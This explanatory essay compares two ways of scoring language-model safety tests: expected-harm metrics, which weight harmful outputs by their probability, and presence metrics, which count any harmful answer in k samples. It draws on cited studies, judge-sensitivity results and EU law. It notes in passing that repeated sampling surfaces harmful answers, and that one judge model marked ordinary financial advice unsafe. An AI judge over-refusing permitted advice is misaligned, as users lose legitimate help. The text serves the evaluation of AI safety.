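# Should AI safety metrics count rare harmful outputs or weight them by their probability?

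## Two ways to score a model that answers at random

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer one small piece at a time and normally picks each piece partly at random. The same request can therefore get a harmless answer nearly every time and occasionally a harmful one, such as working instructions for a weapon. People who test models for safety have two main ways to score this behaviour. An expected-harm metric weights harmful answers by their chance of appearing, so a rare one adds little to the score. A presence metric counts a request as a failure if any answer in a batch is harmful. Published results use both, often under names that make it unclear which one was used, and a model can score better than another on one metric but worse on the other.

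### How a model draws an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Models*, describe generation as a loop. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one of them, the program adds it to the text, and the loop starts again. The chance of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of token probabilities:

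P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a request for a phishing email and assigns a 98% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 2% to "Sure". Sampling from these probabilities, about one run in fifty begins with "Sure". Because each token depends on the earlier ones, that run is far more likely to produce a usable phishing email than one that opens with a refusal. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce a refusal every time, so a tester who relied on it would never see the runs that begin with "Sure".

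Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that online model services can give different outputs for the same prompt even with greedy decoding. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, it attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together and so alter the rounding in the arithmetic.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models. Each request was run 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the share was still 5% to 12%, though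 some of that was noise in the labelling. At temperature 1, it was 13% to 24%.

### What a judge does

The judge is the person or model that labels an answer harmful or harmless. Most large tests use a language model with written instructions as the judge because there are so many answers to label. Larsen's experiment alone produced 70,080. Many judges return a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off at which an answer counts as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted answers that scored 0.75 or higher as harmful.

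The cut-off for counting an answer as harmful can affect the score as much as the model does. In Larsen's data, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. The harmful share is 40% if only full answers count and 85% if partial answers count too.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the measured rate of harmful answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one greedy answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, then had a single judge model label the answers under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which version was right.

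A judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judge models and found them more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge marked most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give it at all. Any safety score therefore depends on both the model and the judge.

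### The two metrics in words and symbols

A candidate set is the group of answers sampled from a model for one prompt. Testers use candidate sets to measure a model, and some products generate a candidate set internally and show the user a single answer from it.

The harm probability of a prompt, p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. It equals the sum of P(y | x) over every answer y that the judge would label harmful. Angell and colleagues call this query-risk. Its value can change with the model, decoder, prompt, environment or judge. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* specifies all five when defining its own safety probability for AI agents, which take actions as well as write. Larsen's 8 full answers out of 20 give a rough estimate of 0.4, but they were sampled at four different temperatures, so the estimate doesn't describe any single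 setting.

For a test with N prompts, the two metrics are:

Expected-harm metric = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)

Presence metric at k = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − p(xᵢ))^k]

One answer is harmless with probability 1 − p(x). If the draws are independent, all k are harmless with probability (1 − p(x))^k, so the presence formula gives the chance of at least one harmful answer as 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. When k is 1, the two metrics are equal. If the judge also scores severity, the expected-harm metric multiplies each p(x) by the average severity of the harmful answers to that prompt.

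Suppose a model is sampled ten times on one prompt and one answer is harmful. The expected-harm score is 0.1. The presence score at 10 is 1, because at least one of the ten answers is harmful. If nine of the ten were harmful, the expected-harm score would rise to 0.9 and the presence score would still be 1.

Both scores depend partly on chance. If the true probability of a harmful answer to the prompt is 0.1, a fresh set of ten answers has a 35% chance of containing nothing harmful, in which case both scores are 0. Over many such sets, the expected-harm score would average 0.1 and the presence score 0.65.

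A judge's false positives also inflate the presence score far more than the expected-harm score. If every answer to a prompt is harmless, but the judge independently has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the expected-harm score is about 0.01 and the presence score at k = 100 is about 0.63, when both should be zero. Anyone who reports presence at a large k therefore needs either a judge with a very low false-positive rate or a second check of each flagged answer.

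### Chance, severity and possibility

A single safety score can mix up the chance of a harmful answer, its severity, and whether it can occur at all. Combining chance and severity is reasonable, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of a hazardous outcome and the severity of its consequences. But a reader who gets only the combined score can't separate the two.

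*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports an overall score along with its parts, the share of answers that are harmful and the average severity of the harmful ones on a scale up to 100. Multiplying the two parts gives a severity-weighted expected-harm score, but readers can't recover the parts from the product. A model with 1% harmful answers at an average severity of 80 and a model with 40% at an average severity of 2 both score 0.8, though their developers have quite different problems to fix.

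Other scales combine more factors into one score. *SciHazard* (2026) scores each answer by multiplying the hazard level of the question (1 to 5), a 0 or 1 for refusal, and a fraction that reflects how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A nearly useless answer to a level-5 question and a fairly useful answer to a level-2 question can both score 1.25. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the grade "High" covers answers whose worst-case harm is severe and answers whose harm is moderate but likely. That likelihood measures whether an answer would lead to harm in the world once it exists, and doesn't include how often the model would produce it.

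Possibility is a much lower bar than either. A harmful answer is possible whenever p(x) is above zero, and a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every token some probability (truncation rules, which delete unlikely tokens, can change this). People sometimes read a presence score as a test of possibility, and a single harmful answer does prove that p(x) is above zero, provided the judge is right. But finding no harmful answers in a candidate set doesn't prove that p(x) is zero. Angell and colleagues found requests for which a harmful answer turned up only after 10,000 or more samples.

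The word "likelihood" is also confusing, because it can mean the chance that a given output causes harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates from 1 to 7 how likely a given piece of advice is to harm a particular user. Telling someone with no income to take on large debts scores near the top.

The most confusing overlap in names is with *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026), which defines expected harm as severity multiplied by the probability that a user carries out the harm, given the model's response. A language model rates how difficult this would be, in expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and less difficulty means higher likelihood. The definition leaves out p(x), the probability of sampling the response. If one model explains an easy and serious crime on every request and another does so once in a million requests, the harmful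 answer has the same expected harm in this sense for both models, although p(x) differs by a factor of a million. A full estimate of risk would multiply severity by both p(x) and the probability that a user carries out the harm. Here, "expected-harm metric" always means the one built on p(x).

### Where the two scores come from

The presence metric was used in programming before it was used in safety. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues evaluated programs that translate pseudocode into code with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled programs passes its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. One example problem in the paper had a 0.5% chance of success per sample, which gives a 39% chance of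 at least one success in 100 samples.

They also gave a better way to estimate the score. Sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With "harmful" in place of "success", the formula gives the ten answers above a presence score of 0.1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 5 and 1 at k = 10. Because the score depends so much on k, it is hard to interpret when k isn't reported.

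Counting the best of 100 programs makes sense because unit tests can find the one that works. To find a harmful answer in the same way, a person would have to keep asking until it appears and recognise it when it does, which some users do but most don't.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) applied the construction to toxicity. They had several models continue each of 100,000 sentence openings from web text 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They reported the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. They also reported the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more, and is therefore a presence metric at 25. For GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts, the two figures were 0.52 and 0.50,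 respectively.

Neither figure is an expected-harm metric, even though one has "expected" in its name. A higher toxicity probability does not necessarily mean that a model generates toxic text more frequently, although Gehman and colleagues read it that way. With 25 continuations per prompt, a presence score of 0.50 would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic if every prompt had the same harm probability, but 50% if half the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did. Gehman and colleagues describe the detector's score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a high maximum means that the detector gave one continuation a high probability of being toxic, not necessarily that the continuation was extremely toxic.

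*GLaM* (2021), a later paper on a large Google model, also used 25 continuations per prompt. It found that even mild prompts were very likely to yield at least one continuation that most reviewers would call toxic. It also considered the rate, and said that one toxic suggestion in 100 would already be a serious problem for applications.

Comparisons across these studies are unreliable. Stanford's HELM leaderboard uses 5 continuations per prompt, so its results aren't directly comparable with the original results, which used 25, according to Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page. For a prompt with a harm probability of 0.02, the same model has a presence score of about 0.10 at k = 5 and 0.40 at k = 25. The detector used in these studies, Perspective API, is also shutting down. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in *Bye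 Bye Perspective API*. Its last day is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody can score a new model with the detector used for the older scores.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports both average toxicity and a presence score, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of ten. It covers 17 languages. The paper found similar trends on all its metrics and mostly reports the average, but the two scores disagree in one of its comparisons. In the languages with the most training text available, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than bloomz-7b1 (0.197 against 0.182) but a lower presence score (0.264 against 0.342). The cut-off may explain part of this reversal, because the average includes low and middling scores while the presence score ignores anything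 under 0.5. Still, a buyer who wanted the less toxic of the two models would have chosen bloomz-7b1 based on the average and GPT-3.5-Turbo based on the presence score.

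## How the two metrics are related, and what each assumes about harm

Both metrics use p(x), the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to test prompt x. The expected-harm metric averages p(x) over the prompts. The presence metric first converts each p(x) into the probability of at least one harmful answer in k tries, then averages the results. Because this conversion is nonlinear, two models can have the same score on one metric and very different scores on the other.

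### From one answer to k answers

Suppose a tester samples k independent answers to a prompt, and each has probability p of being harmful. On average, kp of the answers are harmful, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the second formula for a set of problems that a model tries to solve, with success in place of harm. It applies the formula to each problem's probability of success before averaging across problems.

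The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply near p = 0 and then flattens. At k = 100, raising p from 0 to 1% lifts the chance of at least one harmful answer from 0 to 63%, and raising p from 1% to 2% adds another 23 points. Raising p from 10% to 11% adds almost nothing, because the chance is already above 99.99%. The slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1), shrinks as p grows, so the curve is concave for any k above 1.

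With a concave curve, averaging the outputs can never give more than the output at the average input (this is Jensen's inequality). Writing p̄ for the expected-harm score:

(1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − p(xᵢ))^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same harm probability. So among models with the same average harm, a model that spreads its risk evenly over prompts has the worst presence score. A model that always answers some prompts harmfully and never does so on the rest has the best, and its score stays at p̄ however large k is. A model with an expected-harm score of 1% can therefore have a presence score anywhere from 1% to 63% at k = 100.

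### Models with the same average harm

In a hypothetical comparison of three models, Model A has a harm probability of 1% on every prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never does to the rest. Model C has a harm probability of 10% on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest.

| Model | Expected-harm score | Presence at k = 10 | Presence at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
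| C: 10% on a tenth of prompts | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| B: 100% on 1% of prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A isn't obviously the worst of these. Someone who repeats one harmful request 100 times will probably get an answer out of A, whatever the request. Repeating a request doesn't help with B, but anyone whose request is among the bad 1% succeeds on the first try. The fixes also differ. B's developer can find the failing prompts by testing each one once and then block them, but this wouldn't work for A because its failures aren't limited to particular prompts.

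A and B differ only when the same prompt is repeated. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes N attempts that each use a fresh random request from N attempts on a single request. If 100 people each send one randomly chosen prompt, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is 63% for both A and B. If one person sends a single randomly chosen prompt 100 times, that chance is 63% for A and 1% for B.

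Real models can move between these patterns. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. With almost no randomness, a prompt nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, as in model B. When prompts move away from those extremes and the average stays the same, presence scores rise but the expected-harm score does not change. Training can push probabilities the other way, towards 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why some models improve at k = 1 but get worse at large k. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, also reports this reversal.

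Concavity also causes errors in estimation. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show that estimating p and then putting the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is biased downward. If p is 1% and a tester estimates it from 100 samples, the estimate is sometimes 0 and sometimes 2% or 3%. The resulting presence scores at k = 100 average about 0.47, while the true value is 0.63. The subset formula from the Codex paper avoids this bias. A tester who pools all prompts into one average rate and uses that rate as p would overestimate the score, reporting 63% for model B instead of 1%.

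### Why a presence score needs a stated k or threshold

When kp is small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to kp. The exact value lies between kp − k(k − 1)p²/2 and kp. With k = 10 and p = 0.1%, for example, the exact value is 0.996% and kp is 1%. So if kp is small on every prompt, the presence score is about k times the expected-harm score, and the two metrics rank models in the same order. A small average p isn't enough, because p can still be large on some prompts. Model B's average is 1%, but p is 1 on its bad prompts, where the approximation fails for any k above 1.

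As k grows without limit, 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 for every prompt with p above zero and stays at 0 for the rest. The presence score then measures only the share of prompts for which a harmful answer is possible. A model that gives every token a nonzero probability can produce any finite text, including harmful ones, so it scores 100% in this limit. A program that typed tokens at random would also score 100%. Because the metric fails all such models in this limit, it can't help anyone choose between them.

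At realistic values of k, the results depend heavily on how many samples the tester draws. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, first with greedy decoding and then with 10,000 samples per request. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer on this metric. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request, and at 10,000 Llama's share was 74.0% and Qwen's was 63.9%.

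Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar jump in an older model, Llama 2-7B. When they gave it 50 undisguised harmful requests, none of their three judging methods counted a success. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, a judge model found a harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder method, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, but some of those answers were incoherent or off topic. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only at matched numbers of responses. In one comparison, an attack that allowed up to 25 answers beat a one-answer attack by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when both had five. The change also altered how the first attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

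Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both figures may be accurate, but their difference doesn't show which treatment is better.

Choosing k, the number of answers sampled per prompt, sets a soft threshold on p, the probability that an answer is harmful. A prompt has an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer when p is about 0.69/k, which is 0.7% at k = 100 and 0.007% at k = 10,000. Prompts mostly pass if p is well below that level and fail if it is well above. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimate a harm probability of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4. At that probability, the request has a 1 in 20 million chance of failing a test with 10,000 samples.

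A tester can also set the threshold directly and count the prompts whose p exceeds it. Angell and colleagues define a measure of this type, the probability that at least one of n future queries has a harm probability above a threshold τ:

1 − P(p(x) ≤ τ)^n

The choice of τ matters as much as the choice of k. With τ at 0.5%, every prompt fails for model A and 1% of prompts fail for model B. Raising τ to 5% reverses the ranking, because no prompts fail for A while 1% still fail for B. Over 100 future queries at that threshold, the formula gives 63% for B and zero for A.

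Evaluators can justify a value of k by tying it to how often a user can try. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures the number of draws until the first unsafe answer and proposes it as a basis for usage limits. If draws are independent, this number averages 1/p, so it carries the same information as p. On any of model A's prompts, the average is 100 draws, but half of users who kept trying would get an unsafe answer within 69. A service that lets each user ask the same question five times a day could reasonably report presence at k = 5 as its daily figure if users can't open new accounts.

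### Expected count and the chance of any

The expected number of harmful answers and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when both are small. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote. They imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and conclude that it would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. This is correct, but they justify it by writing that 1 − (1 − ε)^n is approximately nε, which is 1. The first expression is the chance of at least one harmful output, which is 63% for these numbers. The approximation holds only when nε is well below 1. Their estimates of harm probabilities don't depend on this approximation.

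At a rate of exactly one in a million, about 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, 37% would have one, 18% would have two and 8% would have three or more. The average would be one a day.

The two quantities also respond differently to improvements. At ten million queries a day, the expected count of harmful outputs is 10 and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. If the developer cuts the harm probability tenfold, the expected count falls to 1, but the chance of at least one falls only to 63%. A second tenfold cut reduces the expected count to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%. A company that tracked only the daily chance of a harmful output would see a smaller drop from the first cut than from the second, even though the first prevented nine harmful outputs a day on average and the second prevented fewer than one.

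Another advantage of the expected count is that it doesn't require answers to be independent. Suppose a model is harmless except on one day in a thousand, when a faulty update makes it give 1,000 harmful answers. Its expected count is still one a day, but the chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day is 0.1%. If we assumed the answers were independent, we would calculate that chance as 63%.

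### How harm adds up

Whether it is better to measure the expected number of harmful answers or the chance of at least one depends on how much damage a second harmful answer adds. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous dosage advice to two patients, the second error does about as much damage as the first, so the expected count is proportional to the expected damage. If a model leaks a company's password, leaking it again does almost no further damage, so the chance of at least one leak is the better measure.

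Many harms fall between these cases. Let the first harmful answer do damage s, and let each further one do a fraction r of the damage of the one before. The expected damage from k answers to a prompt is then

s · [1 − (1 − (1 − r)p)^k] / (1 − r)

At r = 0, the expected damage is s times the chance of at least one harmful answer. As r approaches 1, it approaches s · kp, the expected number of harmful answers times the damage from each. With p = 1%, k = 100 and s = 1, the expected damage is 0.63 at r = 0 and 0.79 at r = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r approaches 1.

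The value of r also determines which of models A and B does more damage when users send each prompt 100 times. If r is 1, they do equal damage. If r is below 1, A does more, because B's harmful answers are concentrated on a few prompts, where most of them are redundant. If r is above 1, each repetition does more damage than the last, so B does more, and neither metric captures this case. Fake reviews may work this way, since a handful changes nothing but a few thousand can put a restaurant out of business.

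The presence metric assumes that only the first harmful answer to each prompt matters, then adds the prompts together at full weight. This makes sense if each prompt could release a different secret. If all 500 prompts in a test could release the same password, the presence score overcounts the harm, and the relevant number is the chance that at least one answer across all the prompts contains the password.

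The best argument for adding up harm is that most decisions by most AI systems are individually unimportant. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines stakes as low if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Formally, the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. Under those conditions, a model that errs once in a million answers is a thousand times better than one that errs once in a thousand, but a presence score at k = 10 million would be practically 100% for both.

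But some decisions don't meet the condition, because retraining can't retrieve a leaked password or bring back a person who followed lethal advice. Christiano accepts this, and splits the alignment problem roughly into handling low-stakes decisions and handling catastrophes. He also warns that low-stakes systems can still be dangerous, because a situation can deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that humans don't understand. Harm can still be added up in such cases, but the total is only as accurate as the judge. If each step looks harmless to the judge, the expected-harm score stays at zero while the damage grows.

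The argument for a presence metric is strongest when harm is irreversible and the person asking chooses when to stop. Someone who wants working malware needs only one good answer, which they can copy as often as they like. If they got 99 refusals first, the expected-harm metric would average those in, even though they don't reduce the damage. The first harmful answer does nearly all the damage in such cases, so the right measure is a presence score calculated over the number of attempts a determined person would make.

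Even a very severe outcome has a probability, and a presence score can hide large differences in it. With 10,000 samples per prompt, a prompt that yields malware once in 20 tries and one that does so once in 1,000 both almost always count as failures, although rate limits and account bans would stop many more people in the second case. An expected-harm metric can also cover rare disasters if it gives them enough weight, but its weakness is that someone has to choose that weight. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes an expected-threat score for biosecurity, where a single success by an untrained attacker could be disastrous.

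### Severity weights

Suppose a model gives an insulting answer 1% of the time and usable instructions for a serious attack once in a million answers. If insults have a severity weight of 1 and attack instructions a weight of 10,000, each contributes 0.01 to the expected-harm score. If the weight for attack instructions were 100,000, they would count ten times as much as the insults, and a developer who wanted a better score would work on them first. No test of the model can show which weight is right. A tenfold error in the estimated probability of attack instructions would affect the score as much as a tenfold change in their weight.

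In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) give 65% of the weight in their bias score to how intense the bias is and 35% to how many groups it affects, on the ground that severe bias against a few people may do more harm than mild bias against many. They describe such coefficients as stakeholders' risk preferences, which others could set differently. Their ten-point severity scale also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. That assumption is hard to defend for harms that range from rudeness to mass casualties.

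### The average over the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance. At the 95% level, it is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that CVaR is appealing for language models because an ordinary average reveals little about low-probability events, and a quantile, such as the loss that only 5% of cases exceed, doesn't show how severe the losses beyond it are. CVaR includes their severity because it averages all the losses in that tail.

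The result depends on what counts as a case. If the cases are prompts and the loss is p(x), model A has a CVaR of 1%, because all its prompts carry the same risk. Model B's worst 5% of prompts consist of the 1% that always fail and 4% that never do, so its CVaR is 20%. Model C's is 10%. People recommend both CVaR and presence for catching what an average misses, but this ranking is the reverse of the one by presence at k = 100, because CVaR over prompts is higher when risk is concentrated in a few prompts, while presence at large k is higher when risk is spread thinly across many.

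The cases can also be a model's individual answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version in training, with a reward score in place of a harm score, so the tail is the model's lowest-scoring answers. If the judge only labels answers harmful or harmless, this CVaR again can't distinguish models A and B. One per cent of each model's answers are harmful, so 20% of its worst 5% are. As long as fewer than 5% of answers are harmful, this CVaR equals the expected-harm score multiplied by 20. It adds information only if the judge grades severity.

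*SHARP* is a large test that uses CVaR as its main safety score. Abhishek and colleagues gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models. Three judge models, which didn't know whose answer they were reading, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The method combines the judges' scores in a way that gives extra weight to the harshest, and then merges the four harm scores h into one:

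H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

The formula for H has the same form as the presence formula, but it combines scores for four kinds of harm in one answer instead of combining k answers to one prompt. Four scores of 0.2 give an H of 0.59. Abhishek and colleagues say that the scores and H are not calibrated probabilities, and that only their order is meaningful.

H clusters near 1 for bad answers, just as presence scores do at large k. Ten of the eleven models had a CVaR of H between 0.96 and 1. To spread the scores out, *SHARP* uses −log(1 − H), which it calls cumulative log-risk, and averages it over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The models' averages ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B.

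The abstract of *SHARP* reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. Its main results don't support this for CVaR. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same average log-risk (0.46 and 0.45) and similar CVaRs (3.50 and 3.78). DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large were also close on both measures. The paper's example compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat, whose CVaR was more than three times as high, but DeepSeek-Chat's average was also about eight times as high. Ranking all eleven models by CVaR instead of average only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using CVaR would have made almost no difference to someone choosing among them.

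The design may be part of the reason. *SHARP* sampled one answer per prompt, so its results can't distinguish a prompt that always goes wrong from one that went wrong by chance. Under this design, models A and B would both show harm on about 1% of prompts. A fair test of whether CVaR adds anything to an average would need many samples per prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as judges while being among the models tested, but the ranking by CVaR changed little when Abhishek and colleagues left out any one judge, which makes favouritism less of a concern.

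### The definition of risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it is (European Commission, *Article 3*), and applies this definition to AI systems in general. The definition follows the pattern of product-safety law. Its wording is close to that of the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, as quoted in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA).

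An expected-harm metric with severity weights fits this definition, but "combination" doesn't have to mean multiplication. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out the code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, has signatories estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may express the result as a single score, a probability distribution or a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A matrix shows probability and severity separately instead of multiplying them into one number. A presence score can supply the probability if k matches the use in question, but severity still needs a separate rating.

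The code considers a model's capabilities as well as probability and severity. Signatories normally have to set tiers based on these capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may also include the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Capabilities are closer to what a presence metric measures, because a model that produces a working weapon design in one attempt out of 100 is capable of producing one.

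Other parts of the law apply to single events. The AI Act counts an AI malfunction that leads to one person's death as a serious incident, however many harmless answers the system gave before it. But an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also considers whether a harmful output is reproducible. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. If a provider didn't intend a system for that purpose, the ban covers it only when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. One such image in ten million attempts would hardly count as reproducible and one in ten surely would, but the regulation sets no number of attempts or minimum probability for the cases in between.

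## Estimating harm that almost never appears in a test

For a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the harm probability p(x) can be so small that an ordinary test produces no harmful answers. Testers then have to work out how large p(x) could still be, or find a way to make rare harmful answers appear more often without distorting the estimate.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and the judge finds them all harmless. The obvious estimate of p is zero, but a model with a p of 0.1% would pass the same test 37% of the time. A more useful figure is the largest p that the result leaves plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about small clinical trials, derives it from the chance that n independent trials all come out clean, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p:

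1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 clean answers, the upper limit on p is 0.3%. If p were higher, more than 95% of 1,000-answer tests would include at least one harmful answer.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in its trial, and that regulatory guidance calls for the 3/n limit in such cases. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Language model tests have the same problem. A model with 100 clean answers has a limit of 3% and a model with 1,000 has a limit of 0.3%, but the second model isn't necessarily safer, because these limits depend only on the number of answers tested.

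The limit falls slowly as the test grows. To show that p is below one in a million for a single prompt, a tester would need about 3 million answers to it, none of them harmful.

A clean test is even less reassuring for the presence metric. After n clean answers, the upper limit on the chance of at least one harmful answer in k new ones is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). With 1,000 clean answers, this limit is 3% for the next 10 answers and 26% for the next 100. It reaches 95% for the next 1,000, so a clean test can't rule out a high chance of a harmful answer in a second test of the same size.

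The two metrics also call for different tests. A tester who can collect 10,000 answers could try 10,000 prompts once each or 10 prompts 1,000 times each. If the prompts are a random sample of those that matter and every answer is harmless, the first test puts the expected-harm score below 0.03%. But it reveals almost nothing about any one prompt, since a single harmless answer is compatible with a p of up to 95%. The second test limits p to 0.3% on each of its 10 prompts, but up to 26% of all other prompts could still be bad. Testers should therefore use many prompts to estimate the expected-harm score, and repeat each prompt many times to estimate presence at a large k.

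### A presence score from a few harmful answers

When a test does find harmful answers, the subset formula from the Codex paper, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), turns the count into a presence score. Suppose 3 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the tester wants presence at k = 100. The formula gives the chance that 100 answers picked at random from the 1,000 include at least one of the three:

1 − (900 · 899 · 898) / (1000 · 999 · 998) = 27.1%

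Substituting the estimated rate of 0.3% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 26.0%, which reflects the downward bias of this shortcut. The subset formula is unbiased because any 100 of the 1,000 answers are a fair test with k = 100, and the formula averages over all such subsets.

An unbiased score can still be imprecise. Three harmful answers in 1,000 are compatible with any p from about 0.06% to 0.87% (a 95% interval), and therefore with a presence score at k = 100 from 6% to 58%. For one prompt, the estimate of 27.1% is very rough. Over several hundred prompts, the errors largely cancel, which is the main reason to insist on an unbiased formula.

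The formula can't give a score for any k larger than n, so 1,000 samples aren't enough to calculate presence at 10,000. If c is zero, the formula returns zero for every k, so the 3/n limit is needed in that case.

### What 10,000 answers per request turned up

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests from each of five models at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million answers per model. The requests come from the StrongREJECT benchmark and contain no tricks to get around refusals. One asks how to write a deceptive email to get people's banking details. The table shows, for each model, the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge labelled harmful.

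| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

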